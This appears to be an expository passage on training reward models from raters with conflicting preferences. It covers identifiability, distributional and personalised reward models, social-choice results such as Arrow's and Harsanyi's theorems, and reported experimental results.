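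Developers could instead ask each rater for many pairwise choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these choices identify a rater's weights if the comparisons are varied enough, but the method needs at least as many comparisons as there are features. The language model LLaMA 7B represents each prompt and answer with 4,096 numbers, according to Liu and colleagues, so a reward model built on it could require thousands of comparisons from every rater. The proof also uses the rater's exact probability of choosing each output, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

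Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of offering three options instead of two, using simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. Their method sorts raters into likely groups while training a separate language model for each group. With two options, the best models for the two opposed personalities predicted their preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained with knowledge of each rater's true personality reached 76% and 77%, so the method still missed most of the benefit that the theorem makes possible.

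### Predicting a spread as well as an average

A distributional reward model doesn't need to sort raters into groups. It predicts how widely their scores for an output would vary. In a common version, an output's utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that pairwise labels confound the mean with the spread. If A and B have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, about 92% of choices favour A. Multiply all four numbers by ten and the percentage stays the same.

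Their solution is to add two anchors, which are fixed levels of quality. For each output, the model also learns from labels recording whether it passes a lower level t₁ and a higher level t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal scale that correspond to the chances of passing each level. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the levels are −1 and 1, and a poem has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 50% chance of passing the higher one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If another poem has a 98% chance of passing the lower level and a 50% chance of passing the higher one, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 1. People would value the two poems equally on average but disagree more about the first.

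Fang and colleagues tested this on four datasets where several people or AI judges had compared each pair of answers. They had no human ratings of whether single answers passed the two levels, so they scored the answers with an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set two cutoffs on the scores. After training on MultiPref, a standard 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 71.7% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench. Adding a spread without anchors raised this to 73.2%, and adding anchors raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%.

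Gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P. When trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored models scored between 61.4% and 63.0%, compared with 60.9% for the standard model. When trained on MultiPref, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%.

The anchored models also did best when used to train a small language model or to pick the best of several answers. When the model with a spread had no anchors, the language model trained on it soon exploited its errors. Picking answers by a low percentile of the predicted scores worked better than using a high one, which suggests that penalising uncertainty helps.

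These results show that the anchors improve reward models, but not that they do so by identifying the spread. The anchor labels add information about quality from strong AI models that the three baselines didn't have. Each answer also got only one outside score, which can't show how much people differ over it. And the team judged the final outputs with another single-score reward model, which measured success on one scale rather than how well the outputs served people who disagree.

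Even with perfect anchors, the spread of scores wouldn't distinguish differences of taste from noise. A poem that half the raters love and half hate could have the same standard deviation as one that everybody scores erratically.

### A correct average from very few labels

Shirali and colleagues ask what it would take to train a language model towards the average utility across types of rater. They prove that anonymous labels can't identify even the ranking by average utility. The 60/40 example shows why, since its labels would look the same if every rater preferred A by 0.14.

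Linking just two labels to the same rater helps. The labels can be for different prompts, because the team trains a model to predict how one person's answers go together. The team uses this model to estimate how much the utility differences vary between raters, then corrects the pooled probability for that variance. In the 60/40 example, putting the average of −0.4 into the logistic curve predicts that 40% of choices will favour A, when the true figure is 54%. The correction raises the prediction to 61%, which roughly halves the error but overshoots because the correction is approximate.

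An exact method exists if every type of rater labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which they all agree. The ratio of the two unanimous outcomes has a convenient form:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the raters' utility differences)

Suppose that in a panel of five, three people prefer A by 2 units and two prefer B by 4. These preferences sum to 6 − 8 = −2, and dividing by five gives −0.4, exactly the average that the pooled labels failed to recover. But this panel would be unanimous only about once in 540 attempts, and the method discards the votes from all the others.

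Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods cannot avoid this waste. Their result applies when there are more than three types of rater, all following the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers train the language model directly on the labels, as in direct preference optimisation. Any loss of the usual form that is consistent, meaning that it leads to the right answer with unlimited data, must then ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A method that learns from those pairs uses its data more efficiently but is no longer guaranteed to reach the right answer, even with unlimited data.

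Developers can avoid this conflict by giving up the shortcut and training a separate reward model for each type of rater. They then average the models' scores and use the average to relabel the data before training the language model. This method uses all the votes and keeps the right target, but it requires enough data from each type of rater and takes more compute and storage.

The team tried the unanimous method on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained language model's agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get these labels, the researchers had the simulated raters judge each pair repeatedly until all three agreed. This was free with simulated raters, but a company using human raters would have to pay for every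 discarded vote.

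## Theorems on aggregation: when a combined ranking means something

Several of the methods for mixed raters target the raters' average utility. Whether that target is sensible depends on what it means to combine different tastes, a question economists and voting theorists studied long before reward models existed.

### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose three raters rank three stories from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever story a developer picks, two raters prefer the same alternative. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in the 1780s.

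Dong and colleagues use the same vote shares to show that no score can reproduce such a cycle. A two-thirds share corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, so each story should lead the next by 0.69. Going once round the circle, the leads add up to 2.08. But for any scores at all,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A developer who saw only the scores would think the raters were indifferent, even though each has a firm ranking.

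If three raters ranked three outputs at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) would produce a cycle. With many outputs, random rankings almost always produce at least one cycle. Real tastes aren't random, so these figures are a poor guide to how often cycles occur in practice.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cycles are part of a more general problem. Suppose a finite group of raters each rank at least three outputs, and a rule has to turn their rankings into one complete ranking without cycles. Arrow set four conditions:

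1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If every rater prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
3. The combined order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
4. No rater is a dictator, whose preferences always decide the result.

No rule meets all four. Lambert lists the theorem among the results that make a single score an awkward fit for human preferences.

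Standard reward learning violates the third condition, independence, because it ranks outputs by Borda count. Suppose three raters rank the stories A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and they always choose accordingly. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher score. Now suppose the two raters move C to last place, ranking the stories B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons and B still wins 70%, so A now gets the higher score, even though no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

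There is some justification for this. The two raters' placing C between B and A suggests that they liked B much more than A, and Borda count uses that evidence. But the evidence is unreliable, because it depends on which other stories the developer happened to include.

Sometimes it is reasonable to give up the first condition instead. Suppose stories differ only in how ornate they are, and each rater likes a story less the further it is from their ideal degree of ornateness. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities among an odd number of such raters never form a cycle. The middle rater's ideal beats every alternative. This helps a developer choosing how ornate a story should be, but it helps much less if the stories also vary in humour, length and plot.

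### Can a score violate a unanimous preference?

Arrow's second condition seems a minimal requirement. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against this condition, which they call Pareto optimality, and against pairwise majority consistency. The latter requires the scores to follow the majority's ranking whenever that ranking has no cycles and the reward model can produce it.

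Like Chidambaram and colleagues, they assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features. The reward model must be a weighted sum too. They prove that training then fails both requirements for a broad class of losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. (The losses must be strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, and must be able to fall below their value at zero.)

The two features in their counterexample could be ornateness and wit. Story A has 2 units of ornateness and 1 of wit, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. The larger group of raters values both features equally and ranks the stories A, B, C. The smaller group dislikes ornateness, doesn't care about wit, and ranks them C, B, A. Every pair therefore splits the raters in the same proportion, and the best fit puts B's score halfway between A's and C's. Ornateness alone produces this even spacing, so the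 model gives wit no weight.

Now suppose we add a near-copy of each story, which hardly changes the fit, and make the copy of C 0.01 units less ornate and 0.02 units wittier than C. Both groups prefer this copy to C, but the model gives it a lower score.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the scores. Disagreement keeps the scores from growing large, and within that limit the fit favours common comparisons and big differences between outputs. They prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised case, where the comparisons cover all directions of difference equally and every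 pair is equally far apart. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that raters in a large pool rarely agree unanimously about anything, and they think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that can give every output its own score preserves unanimous preferences. It can still fail majority consistency, but this is not clearly a fault, because a minority may care far more than the majority does.

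Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements when the raters' utilities are weighted sums. It fills the ranking from the top, trying first the outputs that beat the most other outputs by majority vote. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption about utilities. They add a correction to each output's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they leave some of them out. The corrections exist only for outputs that raters have already judged, so for new outputs they train a plain weighted sum to violate the requirements less often. On one dataset of human judgments, this weighted sum had 16% fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry fit.

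### Richer features expose more cycles

Dong and colleagues study how the features a reward model uses affect what it can learn from raters who disagree. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the model's predictions are than those of a predictor that knew the true vote shares. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = representation loss + aggregation loss

Representation loss arises because the model treats different outputs as the same. Even among the outputs it does distinguish, no score fits the votes, and this causes aggregation loss.

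The cycle of three stories shows both. Suppose A has a happy ending, B has a twist, and C has both. A model whose only input is whether the ending is happy can't distinguish A from C, so it pools A's win over B with C's loss to B. The result is an even split, which the model fits perfectly. All its excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, comes from representation. A model with both features as inputs can distinguish all three stories, so the preferences it has to fit form a cycle. Its excess loss is also about 0.057 per comparison, all of it from aggregation.

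The general theorem allows raters to have different utilities and assumes that each richer set of features keeps every distinction made by the poorer one. As the features get richer, the lower bound on representation loss falls or stays level, while the lower bound on aggregation loss rises or stays level. When Dong and colleagues fitted scores to ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers, the two losses moved in these directions, and their total was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

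Where the total loss rose in that last result, the likely cause is imperfect fitting. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, richer features of this kind can't raise it, because the model could ignore the additional ones. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing where loss comes from. A larger model can reduce the first kind of loss, but nothing will remove the second as long as everyone shares one score.

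### Whose units?

Arrow's conditions exclude information about how strongly anyone prefers A to B. Noisy choices carry some of this information, since a rater who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is known, unless those strengths can be compared between people.

Bradley-Terry scores don't make them comparable. In the underlying model, a rater feels some difference in value between two outputs, and random noise disturbs her choice:

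P(rater i chooses A) = σ(felt difference / τ_i)

Here τ_i is the size of rater i's noise. From the labels we can estimate only the ratio of her utilities to τ_i, so her utilities are measured in units of her own noise. Dong and colleagues, like most researchers, set τ to 1 for every rater.

Suppose Marta enjoys A more than B by 2 units, and Joel enjoys B more than A by 1 unit. Marta's noise is 2 and Joel's is 0.25. Marta chooses A 73% of the time, which gives her a score difference of 1 in favour of A. Joel chooses B 98% of the time, which gives him a score difference of 4 in favour of B. Adding their enjoyment would favour A by 1, but adding their scores favours B by 3 because Joel's lower noise gives his preference more weight.

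One defence of this weighting goes back to the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in 1881 that the smallest difference in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. On this view, dividing by the noise is right if the noise reflects that threshold. But some people notice more without enjoying more. Edgeworth's standard would give Sancho's kinsmen more weight than other drinkers only because they could taste the key and its thong.

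A developer could instead put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but that would be a decision about fairness and wouldn't show how much people enjoy stories.

### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. It concerns lotteries, such as a 30% chance of a rhyming poem and a 70% chance of an unrhymed one. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries, and those of whoever decides for the group, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decider. It follows that the decider's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

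This is a strong conclusion from modest premises, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. To argue for equal weights, Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had the same chance of ending up as any member of the group. That person would maximise average utility, but would first have to decide how Marta's enjoyment compares with Joel's.

Preference labels also fit the premises badly. Lambert lists the axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and argues that essentially none of them holds for raters, whose preferences drift, depend on framing and can be cyclic. Raters choose between outputs rather than lotteries, so even if their preferences were perfectly consistent, a utility that predicts how often Joel picks B need not predict which gambles he would accept.

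The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding up utilities ignores fairness. If two equally large groups of raters want different poems and gain equally from getting them, the sum is the same whether a system always writes for one group or tosses a coin each time. Most people would think the coin fairer. A developer who agrees with Diamond has a reason to keep both kinds of poem, even though doing so doesn't raise the sum.

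### Blending two styles

Even if raters' utilities were comparable, an average style might please nobody. Suppose half the raters want stories with ornateness 0 and half want ornateness 1. The table shows average dissatisfaction under three policies, for different assumptions about how dissatisfaction grows with distance from a rater's ideal.

| Dissatisfaction equals | Always 0, or always 1 | Always 0.5 | Half the stories at 0, half at 1 |
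|---|---|---|---|
| The square of the distance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The square root of the distance | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If harm grows with the square of the distance from a rater's ideal, small departures hardly matter and large ones matter a lot, so the middle is the best single style. If it grows with the square root, most of the harm comes from the first step away from the ideal. Either extreme is then a better single style than the middle, and alternating between the extremes is better for both camps than always using the middle. Room temperature is probably like the first case, and a poem that rhymes in half its lines may be more like the second.

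Choices can reveal which case applies only if raters are sometimes inconsistent in their own choices. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and each picks her ideal over the opposite extreme 98% of the time. The middle style then beats an extreme in 61% of comparisons under the square of distance and 41% under the square root, so a reward model would rank the styles correctly in both cases. If the raters were ten times as decisive, both figures would be 50.0%, because each camp would rank the styles by distance, and that ranking is the same for either shape.

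### How much welfare can the labels hide?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm this can do. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by what a training method achieves, in the worst case. Every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with those utilities multiplied by a number β, which is the same for everyone. The number of raters is unlimited. If each answers once and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

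(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The limit is 1.08 at β = 1, where a rater picks a perfect output over a worthless one 73% of the time, so a good method loses little. It rises to 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.0 at β = 10. Decisive raters make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one output to another.

The proof uses a population whose votes don't reveal which story has the highest average utility. For example, with β = 4, about 9% of raters would get a utility of 1 from one special story and 0 from the rest. The other 91% would get 0 from the special story and 0.05 from each of the others. Votes would then split evenly between any two stories, even though the special story has an average utility of 0.094 and the others only 0.045. Since the votes look the same whichever story is special, a developer can only guess which one it is.

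Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It searches for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes, rather than scoring each output. For the cycle of three stories, it would output each story a third of the time. Standard reward training does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit above.

Those figures assume the trained model can move any distance from its starting point. If it has to stay close, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an output that the starting model almost never writes, because the scores then fit those comparisons at the expense of the ones that matter. Gölz and colleagues add that Arena's leaderboard uses the same formula, so its top model could in principle serve users much worse than a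 lower-ranked one.

These bounds describe worst cases, and results on typical data may be much better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, cites a reply that describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The bounds also assume that utilities can be compared between people, since they cap everyone's utility at 1 and give everyone the same β. A ratio of utilities also depends on where zero is set. If every rater got an extra 0.5 from every story, the choice that doubled welfare before would barely improve it.

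### Serving the worst-off group

A high average can leave a small group with nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward can't align a model with divided groups. They assume a finite number of groups and rewards that are weighted sums of bounded features. For a given group, they compare the model trained on the pooled reward with the model that would be best for that group, and prove that

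shortfall ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η) / w²

where η is the group's share of the raters and w is again the weight of the training penalty. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it measures how much further this group is from some other group than any third group is, and the theorem applies only if that number is positive. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual.

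The paper's impossibility result shows that if two groups want different things, no single model can be the best possible one for both, however the developer trains it. This is weaker than the name suggests, because it doesn't show that a shared model must serve either group badly.

Their alternative, max-min training, learns a separate reward for each group and trains the model to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. In an experiment with raters simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model trained on ten majority raters for every minority rater predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. The language model trained on it beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's taste and 45% by the minority's. Max-min training raised these figures to 58% and 60%. But a single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group reached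 56% and 52%, so balancing the data alone produced nearly half of the minority's gain. The test had only 50 prompts.

Max-min training needs a stronger comparison between people than adding scores does, because the developer must know which group is worse off. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, adding 10 to all of one group's scores could make training ignore that group. The developer has to choose a zero for each group, such as the group's average score for the starting model.

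The rule can also choose a bad compromise. For the two camps with ideals of 0 and 1, the best single style for the worst-off camp is 0.5, whether dissatisfaction is the square or the square root of the distance from a camp's ideal. With the square root, that style leaves each camp with a dissatisfaction of 0.71, while alternating equally between 0 and 1 would lower each camp's average to 0.50.

### When raters share a target

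These difficulties don't arise in the same way when raters are trying to find the same answer. Ge and colleagues note that fitting scores by maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition that treats disagreement as noise around a common truth. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic result of this kind. If a question has two possible answers, and each rater is independently right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

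The same reasoning applies to cycles caused by rater error. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and each rater judges every pair independently and is right 60% of the time. With three raters, the majority votes form a cycle about 23% of the time. With 101 raters, that falls to about 2%. Adding raters makes cycles caused by error less likely, but it does not remove a cycle caused by three equally common tastes.

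Independence is the demanding condition, since more raters can't correct a mistake that they all share.

### When everyone must share the result

A combined ranking can also be useful when raters share no target but must live with one decision. A printed anthology has one cover, and a chatbot needs some default policy on dangerous requests. Such decisions can still be meaningful under Arrow's theorem, but the developer has to choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up and defend that choice to the people who lose. If those people had a fair say under a rule they agreed to, as in Coyne's authority model, they have a reason to accept the result even though it doesn't measure the quality of the cover.

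A chatbot writing a poem or story for one reader usually doesn't have to choose a single response for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest example. Two equally common types of user have different favourite responses, and each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Any shared policy, including a coin toss, gives an average utility of 0.5, while a system that knows each user's type can reach 1. The paper also proves that when almost all members of a group share a favourite, and the system is free to serve it, the paper's method can bring that group's distortion close to the ideal value of 1.

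One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. People were grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. When Nash learning chose one mixture of coffees for everybody, the worst-served group could have had 28% more utility from its own best mixture. When the mixture could depend on group membership, the figure was 8%. Serving all four coffees equally often, which ignores the votes, gave 12%, so the worst-served group did better that way than under the single learned mixture.

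## Training experiments: shared, distributional and personalised reward models

A system with accurate information about each reader's tastes can serve two people when no shared policy could satisfy both. But it has to learn those tastes from data, and most people will never label many outputs. How much of the theoretical gain is achieved in practice depends on what the system learns about each person, and on whether people's tastes are strong and stable enough to show up in their labels.

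### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model is the smallest change to the usual design. It returns a mean and a spread for each output, and training adjusts both until the predicted choices fit the labels. The developer then has to choose how to rank outputs using the two numbers.

Suppose a daring poem has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by the mean puts the daring poem first. If the spread reflects differences between raters, a cautious developer might instead rank by the tenth percentile, the score that nine raters in ten would exceed. The safe poem then ranks first, with 0.54 against −1.56 for the daring one. Under either rule, every reader gets the same poem. A developer can use the spread to predict that people will disagree, but not to identify who wants which poem.

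Evidence from human labels gives only modest support for distributional reward models. *Diverging Preferences* found that they were better than single-score models at identifying response pairs that divide raters, but still far from reliable. The variance-aware models with anchors improved on benchmarks, but much of that gain may come from their extra AI labels.

A cheaper approach keeps the single score and trains it less hard on pairs where people probably disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had the language model Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times. They turned its votes into a margin:

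m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. They then subtracted the margin from the score difference in the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With a margin of 1, the chosen output must lead by one more point to reach the same loss as with no margin. When the chosen output already leads by 1 point, training pushes the scores apart nearly twice as hard for a unanimous pair as for an evenly split one.

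To test this, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs from six datasets. For the 106 prompts with more than one correct answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on PRISM, which the model had not trained on, though this comes from only 25 pairs.

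The three people were guessing about others, and the women in Vienna who did the same for abstract paintings did it poorly. Ten answers from one language model also reflect that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how ten people differ. The formula doesn't account for which side the votes favour. If Llama rejects the human's choice ten times out of ten, the margin is still 1, so training pushes hardest towards a label that may well be a mistake.

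### Sorting raters into groups

A mixture model gives each of several groups of raters its own reward and treats each rater's group as unknown. Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, given her choices and the current rewards. The second refits each group's reward, weighting each rater's labels by that probability.

The system can assign a new reader to a group in the same way. Suppose 60% of readers belong to a group that picks rhyming poems 88% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks unrhymed ones 88% of the time. If a new reader picks an unrhymed poem, the chance that she belongs to the rhyme-loving group falls from 60% to 17%. If she picks another, it falls to 3%. Two labels are enough here because the groups' tastes are so different. A reader who likes rhyme only in limericks would fit neither group.

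Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested a mixture on tutoring. Their system could answer in six styles, such as proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Each student asked 24 questions and picked one of two answers to each. The system learned the kinds of student from finished sessions, then inferred what the current student was like during a new session. They measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the student's best options. Compared with showing random pairs, their method removed 44–48% of the avoidable shortfall, a little over half of what a reference method achieved by choosing each student's weights in hindsight.

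A language model played all of these students from written profiles. Two members of the team also judged which answers the described students would prefer. They agreed with the language model 73% and 74% of the time, and with each other 70% of the time. So the model predicts an imaginary student's preferences roughly as well as a person does, but the study did not ask real students for theirs.

*MoF* (2026) describes another mixture, which stores no separate parameters for individual users. It had the best average rank among the methods tested on LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's histories. But LaMP mostly tests whether a system can predict or imitate what a person wrote, not whether it can predict which of two answers the person would choose.

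### A personal mix of shared components

People don't have to fall into groups at all. A more general design gives each person a score of their own:

r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_i

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, the same for everyone, that describes output y for prompt x, and θ_i holds person i's weights. The dot means the weighted sum of features that several of the theorems assume. Estimating every weight separately could take thousands of comparisons per person.

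Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a method from 2025, gets round this by assuming that people differ in only a few ways:

1. A language model, which stays fixed, turns each prompt and output into its list of numbers.
2. Training on many people's labels finds a few shared components. Each component gives every output a score, and each person in the data gets one weight per component.
3. For a new person, the developer keeps the components and estimates only her weights.

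Suppose poem A scores 2 on one component and −1 on another, and poem B scores 0 on both. If Marta's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, A is worth 1.4 to her, and she should pick it about 80% of the time. If Joel's are 0.1 and 0.9, A is worth −0.7 to him, and he should pick it about 33% of the time. The components may or may not match qualities that people could name. Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* describes PReF, a similar method that uses a handful of comparisons to learn how much a user values traits such as humour, brevity and formality.

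LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so if Marta loves exactly what Joel hates, LoRe needs two opposite components to represent them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. It also splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal departure from it. Setting all the departures to zero shows how much personalisation contributes.

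The personal part of the new method had no detectable benefit. The main test used 200 people from a dataset called Community Alignment, who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. Skywork, a single-score reward model, predicted 64% of the held-out choices. The new method predicted 67%, but removing the personal part changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part didn't help even among people with at least 200 comparisons. It also didn't reliably help on PRISM, which has more people but far fewer comparisons from each.

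LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices, largely by memorising them, but its test accuracy was about 61%, lower than Skywork's. LoRe's developers had published higher accuracies, but told Eldagla and colleagues that a data-preparation bug had affected those figures.

The team also tested 60 people whose choices had not been used to find the components. Each supplied 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. With five, the personal score was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared one because it was fitting noise. The gap closed with more comparisons, but the personal score never became more accurate than the shared one.

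### Simulated people are easier

The same method appears to work very well on simulated people. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 personas, each with likes and dislikes along ten dimensions. At least two personas chose differently on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared direction predicted 52% of the held-out choices, barely better than guessing, while a persona's own direction predicted 91%.

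These personas disagree far more than people do. By the formula used for the Vienna paintings, a ceiling of 52% would mean that shared taste made up about 0.5% of the repeatable variation, whereas Vessel and colleagues found 8% even for artworks. The personas also followed their rules without error, so a model that knew the rules could predict every choice. Many earlier successes had the same advantage. For example, the max-min experiment and the test that offered raters three options both used simulated raters with conflicting tastes.

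As a check, the team planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find a strong personal taste with that few labels, as long as the features capture it. But the features may miss much of what people differ over, because they came from Skywork, a model trained to predict pooled preferences. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded tastes.

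Noise may also be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. If these people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, like the ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, perfect knowledge of their tastes would predict at most 80% of their choices. That would leave a gap of up to 13 points between the shared score and this ceiling. The gap could include both shared quality that the model missed and private taste, but nobody can tell how much of each without repeated labels from the same people.

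### Inferring taste from examples

Another design estimates no weights for a new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train one transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the choices of many people. They then show it some of a new person's choices:

1. For each past comparison, the input contains the difference between the two outputs' features and a label, which is +1 if the person chose the second output and −1 if she chose the first.
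2. The input ends with a new pair, whose label is missing.
3. The network predicts the missing label from the earlier ones, without any further training.

In the simple network that the team analyses, past choices work like votes, and those about similar pairs count for more:

log-odds of choosing the second output = average of (past label × similarity between the past pair and the new one)

Suppose a reader once chose a second poem that had one more unit of rhyme than the first, and rejected another that was one unit longer than the first. Now she sees a pair where the second poem has two more units of rhyme and is one unit longer. If we measure similarity by multiplying matching features and adding the results, her past choices contribute +2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the network gives her a 62% chance of choosing the second poem.

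Sun and colleagues prove that for some people this prediction stays wrong however many examples they give. This is again because once a preference is strong, making it stronger hardly changes the choices, and no single correction in the network works for everyone. The proof covers only a network with one simplified layer, so it doesn't justify their claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary logistic regression on enough varied choices would recover her weights, so the choices do contain the necessary information.

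To fix this, the team records how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. Using these times improved predictions for both simulated and real decisions. However, slow readers could appear undecided, and people who click without reading could appear to have strong preferences.

People can also express their preferences in words instead of choices. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues) used data from Amazon and Goodreads to give GPT-5 a person's past reviews and descriptions of other items. With no training on the task, GPT-5 recommended items about as well as a standard method trained on roughly a million interactions between users and items. The paper attributes this to reviews mentioning qualities that many items share, while a click records a single choice. A reader's complaint that a novel is slow,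 for example, is relevant to many other novels. Combining reviews with interactions worked better than using either alone.

These were real customers, but they were choosing products and books, and people may disagree more about those than about two chatbot answers to the same question.

The designs ask for very different amounts of effort from a new person:

| Design | What the system learns about a new person | What the person supplied in tests |
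|---|---|---|
| One shared score, or a predicted spread | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mixture (Puech and colleagues) | Which kinds of user she resembles | 24 choices, one per question (simulated) |
| Weighted components (Eldagla and colleagues) | One weight per component | 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices |
| Past reviews in context (Cruz and colleagues) | Likes and dislikes she has put into words | Reviews she had already written |

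### Does knowing the user help?

Two recent studies seem to give opposite answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Zervas (2026) estimated users' preferences and used them to choose among responses that different language models had already written. Compared with always using the model with the highest average utility, a system that considered only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54%, and one that also considered the user's preferences had a predicted win rate of 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the user. The personalised system also picked models with lower average benchmark scores.

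Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, started from real users' conversations with a chatbot. Language models extracted facts about each user, and three hired annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five models then answered the prompt, given those facts. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic answers. The best two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above the neutral point of the comparison scale.

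Part of the conflict arises because "no better" includes ties. If 45.4% of the personalised responses were better, 24.6% tied and 30% were worse, counting each tie as half a win would give them a win rate of about 58%. The shares for ties and losses are invented to illustrate that a majority of "no better" verdicts doesn't mean personalisation lost.

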